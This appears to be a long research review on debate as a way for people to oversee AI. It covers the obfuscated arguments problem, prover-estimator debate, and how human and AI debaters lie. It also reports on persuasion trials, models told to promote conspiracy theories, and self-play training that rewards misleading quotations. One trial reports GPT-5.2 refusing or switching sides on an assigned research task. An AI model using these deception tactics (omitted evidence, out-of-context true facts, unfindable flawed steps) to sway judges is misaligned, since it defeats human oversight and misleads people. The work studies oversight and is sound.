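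Cross-examination does not help with an argument that neither debater can check. Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction the jets had to be equal, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Because she played both roles, a difference in skill between the debaters cannot explain the failure.

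### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). Both debaters know the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano believed a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied, and they had no fix for the problem.

They also gave a recipe in formal logic that lets us quantify the problem. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. He picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. He offers two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is false. It is "if A, then F" if A is true and "A" if A is false, so neither debater knows which step is false.

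He can defend any step X in the same way. He picks a new statement B that is as likely to be true as false, and replaces X with the pair "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". Both are true when X is true, and exactly one is false when X is false. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of steps but still leaves exactly one error. After ten rounds, a single false step has become 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 steps, of which 1,023 are true. An honest expert asked about any one of them has to say it is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

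To expose the error, the honest debater has to choose the correct half at each of the ten splits. If he guesses, he succeeds in one debate in 1,024. In the others, the debate ends on a true step and the dishonest debater wins. A debater who picks the correct half nine times in ten still reaches the error in only 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, of debates. To reach it in 90 per cent of debates, the accuracy the OpenAI team wanted from judges, he would have to be right at each split about 99 per cent of the time.

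The judge can't solve the problem by checking steps at random either. If she checks 50 of the 1,024, she has about a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one. She also can't reject a long argument whenever the opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and in both cases every step she checks holds up.

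Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be composite but that nobody has factored. The honest debater gives a test that shows it is composite, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could factor the number. In this case a judge might notice that checking a proof is much easier than finding factors, and so expect an honest debater to find a flaw in a bad proof but not in a false claim about factors. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. Two partial arguments for correct answers already had about 30 steps each, with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single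 step to favour the honest side.

The theoretical results about debate avoid this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited ability and can always find the error. On that assumption, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do a polynomial amount of computation, we can trust only answers to problems in the much smaller class MA. These problems have short proofs that a judge can check using random sampling, so a debater could just write out the whole argument instead of debating.

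The evidence that such arguments work in practice is thin. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the debates, and that the team had not robustly shown that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will. They had constructed several and judged them by eye, without systematically asking other experts to find the errors, and they published no figures for how often the dishonest side won. The physics debates therefore show that practised people can find promising dishonest strategies, but not how often those strategies would fool a judge. Even so, lying no longer seemed extremely difficult, as it had informally in the cat and dog game, once the questions were harder and the players were trying to break the rules.

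### Replies to the obfuscation problem

Michael and colleagues point out that the physics team used a rigid structure and picked tricky questions to probe the limits of debate. In their own debates about stories, where debaters could quote evidence and judges could ask questions, they saw no serious problem of this kind, so it does not arise everywhere. But an honest debater can reread a short story and check each claim against the text, which leaves a liar little room to hide an error. Debate is meant for questions where nobody can do that, and Michael and colleagues recommend watching for the problem on harder questions.

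They also suggest a way to limit the damage. If judges report probabilities, a judge who can't follow a debate can stay close to 50 per cent, and the overseer can set the verdict aside. In the worst case, judges could favour a debater only when he has proved his answer. Debate would then lose much of its power, because an opponent's failure to refute a claim would no longer count in the claim's favour. The suggestion also relies on judges knowing when they can't follow a debate, and the New York judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

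*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more fundamental change to the rules, giving the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The older rules required the honest debater to find the flaw in the argument, whereas here Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither of them can find one.

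Suppose Alice is defending the false claim F from the logic example and offers the steps "A" and "if A, then F". Bob doesn't know which is false, so he gives each a probability of 50 per cent. These probabilities are too low to establish F, so Alice has to show that one of them should be higher. But she doesn't know which step is false either. If she argues for a higher probability for A, she will be wrong half the time, so on average she gains nothing. The liar is therefore at a disadvantage when nobody can find the flaw, whereas under the older rules this helped her.

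Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this protocol. An honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one who obfuscates, with computing effort comparable to hers. The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The correct answer has an argument that the debaters can break down into small questions, whether that answer is yes or no, and human judgment settles those small questions correctly.
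- The honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims.
- The prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against herself.

Stability is the most restrictive of these. An argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps to be true is not stable, because lowering each step from certain to 99.9 per cent likely can leave a large chance of a fatal error. The protocol therefore rejects such an argument even when it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They say that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety, because without it the protocol can reject a true answer but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. They also consider it natural to distrust a conclusion that depends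 very precisely on many rough judgments.

Whether the remedy is useful then depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano were pessimistic about a similar question. They thought debate could be trusted only where an argument was short, or robust enough to survive all but a large number of errors, and they believed that many important decisions cannot be justified in either way. A robust argument might have 1,024 steps and fail only when at least 100 of them are wrong. If it does fail, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of catching an error.

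Three new co-authors found a mistake in the theory's main theorem, which came from the earlier definition of stability, and a revision of July 2026 fixes it. The remedy would be hard to test fully with people. They could play the prover and the estimator, but nobody can run a person against herself many times to work out the estimator's best reply. The theory also doesn't deal with shifting definitions, since it treats every subclaim as simply true or false.

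### What a human liar's win or loss shows

In their interview, Filan suggested that AI systems could certainly break any debate protocol that people can break, and asked Barnes how anyone could gain confidence in a protocol that people had failed to break. Barnes did not expect strong assurance to be possible, but she hoped for better evidence than people's failed attempts, such as an argument that a rule excludes a whole class of strategies, like the reasoning behind cross-examination.

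A human liar's win is strong evidence against a protocol because a model can use the same strategy. A strategy that reliably beats honest debaters lowers the ceiling described earlier for every system that can copy it. The exceptions are when the honest person argued badly and a better honest debater could have won, or when the rules can be fixed in a way that is practical only with models, such as using copies of a model for cross-examination. Neither exception clearly applies to obfuscated arguments, since Barnes could not answer her own argument about the pipes, and cross-examination does not reveal where an error is if the liar doesn't know either.

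A human liar's loss is much weaker evidence in the protocol's favour, and how weak depends on the liar's skill. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a protocol has a winning lie, and that the liars in an experiment would find such a lie one time in five. If they find it, we know it exists. If they don't, the probability falls only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent. If the liars would find it nine times in ten, the same failure would lower the probability to 9 per cent. We can't infer the liars' skill from judge accuracy alone, because the judges may be equally accurate whether no winning lie exists or the liars were too weak to find one.

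## How human liars compare with language models

In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the New York students' roles to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and put it in front of the same judges. The students were much better liars. In trials from 2025 and 2026, models mostly did better than people, but the persuaders had no opponent, and lying is harder when someone can answer back.

### GPT-4 against the students

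The GPT-4 conditions used the same kind of question and the same rules as the human ones, and people judged both. GPT-4 argued both sides in the debates and played the single expert in the consultancies.

| | Human debate | GPT-4 debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 87 | 96 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | 362 | 127 | 402 | 169 |
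| Share of quoted text that repeats earlier quotations | 3% | 35% | 2% | 26% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.20 | −1.24 | −1.16 |

The difference between the first two columns, 84 per cent correct verdicts with people (130 of 154) and 78 per cent with GPT-4 (68 of 87), could easily be due to chance. A standard test gives p = 0.22, with a 95 per cent interval for the gap of −4 to 17 percentage points. Michael and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between judges, gives p = 0.26. A reliable test of a gap this small would need about 600 debates in each condition. Even if the gap were real, it would be hard to tell which change caused it, because GPT-4 replaced both the honest and the dishonest debater.

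The consultancies are better evidence about lying, because only one expert speaks. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right one (74 per cent). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 shows the judge which side it is on when it lies badly or accidentally makes a good argument for the other answer. An honest consultant gives no such signal, so the judge continues to doubt it.

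If each set of consultancies was split evenly between true and false answers, the difference between how often humans and GPT-4 lied successfully has a p-value of about 0.01. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between the debates provides, even though it comes from fewer than 90 sessions.

GPT-4's limited use of quotations helps explain why it was unconvincing. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and judges complained that they could not reliably get it to quote more. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. They also rated its evidence slightly lower, at 2.2 compared with 2.5 for people. In both GPT-4 conditions, the judges' average score was below −1, which is what a judge would get by stopping immediately at 50 per cent confidence.

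Human consultants mostly deceived judges by leaving things out. In 13 of the 25 human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues attributed only two of the mistakes to rhetoric or style.

One example comes from a story called "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells small arms to Cuban agents. Judges were asked why he does this, and the right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats. In a debate between people, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov welcoming any disturbance close to the United States, and the judge moved to 70 per cent confidence in the wrong answer. The honest debater then pointed to a later scene where Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended at 99 per cent confidence in the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question,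 a human consultant argued for the wrong answer with no opponent to bring up the invoice, and the judge got it wrong.

Leaving out a passage requires some judgement about what matters in the story but very little invention. Debate is best at stopping this kind of deception, because the opponent can quote the missing passage. The students' 40 per cent success rate therefore shows that they could mislead a judge who had nobody else to ask. It is weaker evidence that they could defend a falsehood against someone who knew the story.

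### What held GPT-4 back

GPT-4's poor results may have had causes other than a lack of ability. The team added the AI debaters only in July 2023, so judges first saw GPT-4's arguments after months of practice with human debates and almost none with models. The group of participants also changed over the year. Judges' success varied much more when the consultant was GPT-4 than when it was a person, perhaps because some judges learned how to question a model sooner than others. Judges advised one another to ask GPT-4 about the answer it was not defending, because its replies often revealed when it was lying.

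Michael and colleagues also did not try very hard to make GPT-4 lie well. They gave it the rules, two sample transcripts of human play, and an instruction to persuade the judge without ever conceding, but no guidance on how to mislead someone. They even instructed it to support every statement with evidence and logical reasoning. The students discussed tactics for lying as a consultant in their feedback meetings, such as saying that the story contained no evidence for the other answer when the judge asked for some, and acting cooperative when the judge became suspicious. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting might have produced a better liar.

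OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which Michael and colleagues think may partly explain why it lied so badly. GPT-4's 13 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well a model of similar ability could lie after being trained to debate.

### Persuasion against skilled people

There is now clear evidence that models are better than people at persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

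The researchers tried hard to find persuasive people. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

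| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | Models' advantage, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Elite debaters achieved roughly two thirds of the models' effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for every debater and online worker, and the best was still 4 points below the models. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

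Coaching is relevant to debate experiments because Irving and Askell hoped that practice and selection would produce strong enough human debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the elite debaters eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

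The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

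This matters for debate, where the rules limit how much each side can write. The New York limit of 750 characters allows about 125 words, which is less than half of what the models wrote per message and more than twice what the elite debaters wrote. The software also released the debaters' speeches together, so writing faster would not have helped. Under such rules, a model from early 2026 might be no more persuasive than a well-coached human debater, so the students in New York may have been a better stand-in for such a model than the headline comparison suggests.

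This reasoning may not apply to models trained to win within a word limit. The researchers used ordinary commercial models without such training and instructed them to persuade by providing information. A model that had practised making short arguments to a judge might learn to use 125 words much better than these models did.

### Persuasion towards wrong answers

Arguing for a policy isn't lying, because people can reasonably disagree about policies. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to dishonest advice. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. On each question, a partner, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a randomly assigned answer. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker gave that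 answer. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers followed Claude 45.7 per cent of the time and people 35.4 per cent of the time, a difference of 10.3 points (interval 5.9 to 14.8). Quiz takers working alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time. Lies from people lowered this by 7.8 points and lies from Claude by 15.1, about twice as much. When the assigned answer was right, quiz takers followed Claude only 3.5 points more often than people, though there was less room for improvement because they already followed honest people 85 per cent of the time.

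The human liars in this trial were online workers with no special training. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Liu and colleagues also tested the model DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the earlier human partners on the question types that both had faced. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek's lies 34.7 per cent of the time and people's lies 28.2 per cent. A debating team would probably have done better than these workers, so the trial shows that models lie better than ordinary paid people, but it did not test skilled liars.

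A larger set of experiments on false beliefs did not include human persuaders. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable, so arguing for the mostly false theories had no clear disadvantage on average, although arguments against them more often produced very large changes of mind.

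Part of the reason may be that people are bad at noticing false claims in conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied. The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If a judge can't screen out false claims without help, a liar's success in a debate will depend heavily on whether the other debater can.

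### Adding an opponent

None of these persuaders faced a rival who could answer them, whereas a dishonest debater has to persuade the judge while an opponent with the same information looks for mistakes. In terms of A(h, d), judge accuracy as a function of the two debaters' skills, these trials cover the dishonest side with no honest side present.

Models may lose some of their advantage in that situation, because a persuader who succeeds by making many claims gives an opponent many chances to find a false one. In New York, judges usually turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, though the rules did not tell them to. But refuting a claim often takes more space than making it. If a dishonest debater fits six false claims into 750 characters, the honest debater may have room to answer only two of them properly, and the judge may believe the other four.

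The little evidence available suggests that rebuttal helps. After the conversations in which the modified GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them. They also used a second copy to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended almost 6 points below where it had started. But the second copy spoke last and nobody defended the lie, so its task was easier than an honest debater's.

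Carro and colleagues come closer to the right comparison. Their human judges considered little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 played every expert. When two copies debated, judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. When judges heard from a single consultant, it went from 51 to 49 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so it could not help judges on its own, but the same model could help them once it had an opponent. This is encouraging for debate, but the experiments included no human debaters, so we can't tell whether a person would have lied better or worse than Claude when facing rebuttal.

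The New York study therefore remains the only direct comparison of how well people and models lie when an opponent can rebut them. GPT-4 was rated low for engaging with opponents, which suggests that responding to them was one of its main weaknesses. The newer persuasion trials don't test whether models have overcome this.

### Effort and consistency

Psychology experiments give a mixed picture of how weak people are at lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that people could tell lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Judges identified only 47 per cent of lies as lies. So an ordinary person can often get away with a lie, at least when the listener has little to check it against. The New York judges, who could ask questions and demand quotations, caught 60 per cent of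 human consultants' lies.

Lying takes more effort than telling the truth. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 114 experiments on response times and found that people were slower when they lied, by about one standard deviation. Interviewers can exploit this extra effort by asking people to tell their story backwards or asking questions they have not prepared for. *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) reviewed such methods and found that they raised the accuracy of lie detection from 56 to 71 per cent.

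A written debate removes much of this effort. The New York students could reread the story and everything they had already written, and they did not have to respond within seconds. A liar still has to build a false account that fits the quotations, but she doesn't have to hold it in her head while someone watches her. The interview results therefore probably overstate how much mental effort handicapped the human debaters. They apply better to games like Irving and Askell's 15-second challenge, where players have to invent details on the spot.

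A language model also has its earlier statements in the text it works from, but it can still be inconsistent. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. In many of the conversations where it failed to do this, it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. It changed sides because those facts did not support the theory, whereas a human liar contradicts herself because she has lost track of her story.

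People do not seem to tire enough over a few hours of work to become noticeably less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in human persuaders' effectiveness over a series of conversations, even though they often held several in a row. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, human persuasion stayed level over the ten questions, while the models became less persuasive. Claude began about 13 points ahead, and its lead shrank by roughly one point per question. Almost all of this decline occurred when it argued for wrong answers, which suggests that quiz takers were learning to distrust it. Fatigue may still matter for people over months of debating or with harder material.

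### Motive and stakes

The larger difference between people and models is probably motive. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies in which people could earn more by misreporting something the experimenters could not check, such as the roll of a die. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible payment, even several hundredfold, made little difference.

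Those people were free to choose whether to lie, whereas experimenters assign a debater to the wrong answer and everyone knows that someone has to defend it. This probably makes lying feel more like part of a game and less like a betrayal. The students had also practiced defending positions they didn't hold. How much reluctance remains is unclear. A dishonest debater may follow the rules and still not invent a scene that isn't in the story, without deciding to hold back.

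Paying liars more when they win may not make them lie better. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003), a review of research on how liars behave, found that signs of lying were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed. Some of those signs, such as a tense voice, would not show up in a transcript, so higher stakes might do less harm in a written debate. But Hackenburg and colleagues offered money for every successful conversation as well as the prizes, and their best-prepared people still did worse than the models. The New York debaters had less reason to push themselves, since they competed mainly for a place on a leaderboard.

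A bonus gives a person a reason to try harder with the skills she already has, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making arguments that won more likely the next time. This process does not inherently penalize lying. The models in the persuasion trials had not been trained this way, so the trials may understate what debate training could produce.

### Models told to argue for falsehoods

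Current models are usually trained in ways that discourage lying, and the effects of this training vary widely between models. Costello and colleagues instructed four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows how often each model tried to promote the theories and how participants' belief in them changed.

| Model | Attempted to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
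|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused outright in 16 per cent of conversations, and in 62 per cent it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. The other three models complied and persuaded people. Claude Opus 4.6 told the fewest falsehoods of the three and changed people's beliefs the most, so a model can mislead people without lying constantly.

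In the experiments with GPT-4o, removing the model's safeguards hardly changed its effect on belief, because the standard version already promoted the theories. An instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, partly because the model did not make the case at all in 15 per cent of conversations. When it did make the case, it still persuaded people to some extent, often by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. The dishonest consultants in New York did much the same with the stories. People can therefore adopt this strategy because it takes little invention, and models because they are instructed to be accurate.

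In debate experiments, a model's willingness to lie therefore matters as much as its ability. If researchers assigned GPT-5.2 to defend wrong answers and it behaved as it did with conspiracy theories, it would concede many debates or argue for its opponent, and judges would be right nearly every time. The researchers might conclude that debate works when they had measured the model's refusal to defend wrong answers. Human experiments have a similar problem with people who dislike lying, but it is easier to detect in a model. Researchers can count how often the model defends its assigned answer, as Costello and colleagues did, and exclude the conversations in which it doesn't.

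That check would not have fully solved the problem with GPT-4 in New York, which defended its answers, but badly. A model can follow an instruction to lie and still lie less well than its general ability would suggest, because its developer never rewarded it for lying well. To tell whether the model lacked this training or lacked the skill, researchers would have to train it to win debates when arguing for the wrong answer and see how much it improved.

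## Whether honest people argue worse or better than trained models

A judge usually needs the honest debater to make a good case, so we could draw the wrong conclusions about AI debates from human ones even if people lied exactly as well as models. Honest people might make mistakes that models would avoid, which would make debate look worse than it is. They might also argue more fairly and helpfully than a model trained only to win, and debate would then look better than it is. Both could be partly true, since a model might read the story more carefully than a student and still use more misleading arguments.

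### What went wrong in 24 debates

Michael and colleagues read all 24 human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled what had gone wrong. Many debates had more than one label. These were the main ones:

| Problem | Share of mistaken debates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
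| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Debaters did not engage with each other | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Question was faulty | 13% | 3 |
| Honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% | 2 |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 2 |

The top row is the main support for the view that people make debate look worse. In those debates, the honest debater had read the story but didn't use evidence in it that could have helped the judge. The sample is small, though: with 11 cases out of 24, the true share could be anywhere from 28 to 65 per cent.

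Judges also made many mistakes. In eight of the debates, they ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides. One of these was about the story "The Avenger", whose narrator, Robert, kills a man in the opening scene. The honest debater argued that Robert feels emotional about the killing and quoted him crying. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic". The judge moved to 70 per cent confidence in the wrong answer and stopped. She said she would not normally decide after one round but expected no follow-up. The quotation about logic came from a flashback, so the honest debater could have replied that Robert had changed by the time of the killing.

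More skilled debaters would not prevent this kind of mistake. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round, or rewarding them more for being right.

The researchers did not label the debates that judges got right, so we can't tell how much each problem contributes to mistakes. Honest debaters may leave out evidence just as often when they win. Stopping early can also be reasonable. One of the five randomly sampled human debates that the researchers published ended after a single round, with the judge 99 per cent sure of the right answer.

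### Two copies of one model

When a single model plays both sides, neither debater is more experienced than the other, neither gets tired, and both can consult the whole story before every message. Michael and colleagues make a similar point when they compare debate to trials, where critics complain that the more skilful lawyer can win regardless of the facts. Using the same model on both sides may solve this problem, and long debates are much easier to run with models than with people in a courtroom.

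In one of the randomly sampled debates, a misreading hurt the honest debater's case. The question was about the meaning of the title "Jupiter's Joke". The honest debater said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter, but the main character has to bring them there from Mars. The opponent called the claim a lie. The honest debater admitted having read too quickly, but the judge already suspected them of misusing a quotation. She decided that this was their second lie and said she was comfortable voting for the other side "just for that fact alone", although the location of the emeralds had little to do with the question. A model could misread the story too, but it can easily check a detail like this.

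If better honest debating had corrected all 11 verdicts in the top row of the table, judge accuracy would have risen from 84 to 92 per cent, about the highest the team thought possible. But the same model would also argue the dishonest side. If better lying reversed 11 of the 130 correct verdicts, or about one in 12, the gain would disappear.

Nobody counted the mistakes of dishonest debaters who lost, but some clearly could have done more. In another of the five sampled debates, about "The Princess and the Physicist", the dishonest debater stopped arguing in the second round and asked for the judge's vote "because it would make me happy".

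When there is no opponent, greater skill seems to help liars more than honest speakers. If we again assume an even split between true and false answers in the New York consultancies, judges reached the right answer about 88 per cent of the time with an honest person and 74 per cent with an honest GPT-4. This 14-point lead could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and it is about half the 27-point lead that people had over GPT-4 when lying. Liu and colleagues' quiz showed a similar pattern, though there Claude was more persuasive than people. This is partly because honest speakers have less room to improve.

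An opponent may change this balance, but the New York team never matched a person against GPT-4, so their debates can't show whether it does.

The usual measurements can hide whether a model is better at defending true answers or false ones. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures judge accuracy in debates between identical copies of a model. To compare two different debaters, it has each one argue both sides and averages the results, because some answers may be easier to defend. This is fair to the debaters, but it gives the same score to a model that wins 60 per cent of its debates in each role and a model that wins 90 per cent when defending true answers and 30 per cent when defending false ones.

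The evidence is mixed on whether models argue better for the honest or the dishonest side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed, which should help the honest side whenever the model believes the correct answer. But it also found that arguing against their beliefs could lead models to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments.

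Carro and colleagues had groups of model judges discuss a question before deciding, and found signs that falsehood can have an advantage among equals. In groups without diversity, judges in the minority often gave up a right answer and were less likely to correct a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence. In diverse groups the effect was reversed. These models were judges, not trained debaters, so the result is only indirect evidence about debate, but it is a reason not to assume that the truth wins whenever both sides are equally capable.

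### What training to win might remove

A person arguing for the correct answer can draw on habits from ordinary life. She is used to explaining things, may notice when a listener has missed something, and probably wants people to believe her for the right reasons. A model may have picked up similar habits from human writing, but debate training does not directly reward them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that this training gives debaters no motive to tell the truth apart from the effect on the judge.

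In self-play, the same model learns to argue for true and false answers, and it is rewarded for winning, whichever kind it was assigned. If a misleading argument for the truth wins more often than a fair one, training will favour the misleading argument.

How often this happens depends on the opponent. Suppose a fair argument for the true answer wins 70 per cent of the time. A misleading argument for the same answer wins 80 per cent of the time if the opponent fails to expose it, but only 20 per cent if the opponent succeeds. If the opponent exposes it with probability e, its overall chance of winning is

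0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e = 0.8 − 0.6e.

Misleading the judge gives an honest debater a better chance than the 70 per cent from arguing fairly only when e is below one in six. A liar has more reason to mislead, because fair arguments for a false answer are weaker. If those win only 30 per cent of the time, misleading gives the liar a better chance until e reaches five in six. So training to win need not make honest debaters as misleading as dishonest ones. The honest debater's best strategy may well be a fair argument when the opponent is good, but both sides will learn to mislead when their opponents are poor.

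Honest people's advantages are also less dependable than this view implies. In the early trials, some honest debaters overestimated how strong their case was. Michael and colleagues suggest that they suffered from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. The team then let judges ask questions, which would help a model explain itself too.

### What trained debaters do

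The self-play experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides some evidence about how debate training affects a model's arguments. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue both sides of 1,252 questions about QuALITY stories, with a second model as the judge. At each of the debater's turns, they generated two possible speeches, continued the debate from each, and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to greater confidence from the judge.

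After debate training, the model's speeches contained 96 per cent more quoted words. A model trained as a consultant, without an opponent, used 70 per cent fewer, a barely significant change. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that debate training taught the model more generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned more about one judge's weaknesses.

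But quoting more does not guarantee fairer argument. In an excerpt the researchers published, two copies of the fully trained model debated why a family in a story is travelling. One copy said the story "explicitly stated" that the family were missionaries, and quoted a character who wanted to build a community and have many babies. The other said the motive was "explicitly stated" as financial gain, and quoted a grandfather boasting about money he had made. Neither quotation states the reason for the journey. Each copy then accused the other of misinterpreting a character's words.

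One of these copies was defending the correct answer, so at least one honest debater overstated its evidence. The two copies also argued in almost the same way, as we would expect from a model that has learned one method for both roles. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration, so it can't show how often honest debaters overstate their evidence or whether they do it more often after training.

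The experiment also suggests that the opponent did little to discourage misleading arguments. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time when it read a debate, compared with 75 per cent when it read speeches from two consultants who could not see each other's arguments. The researchers found little evidence that the debaters' rebuttals affected the judge's decisions. If rebuttals have little effect, e in the calculation above is effectively low, and a misleading argument for the correct answer may be worth the risk.

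These models may also have kept some human habits. The researchers first trained them on transcripts that included the New York students' debates, and the later training penalised large departures from that starting point. samarnesen (2024) reports in *NYU Debate Training Update* that, at an earlier stage of the project, training on just 102 human transcripts made models noticeably briefer, more combative and better at using evidence. The models also picked up the students' slang. A model trained for much longer, or with a weaker penalty, might lose more of what it had learned from people.

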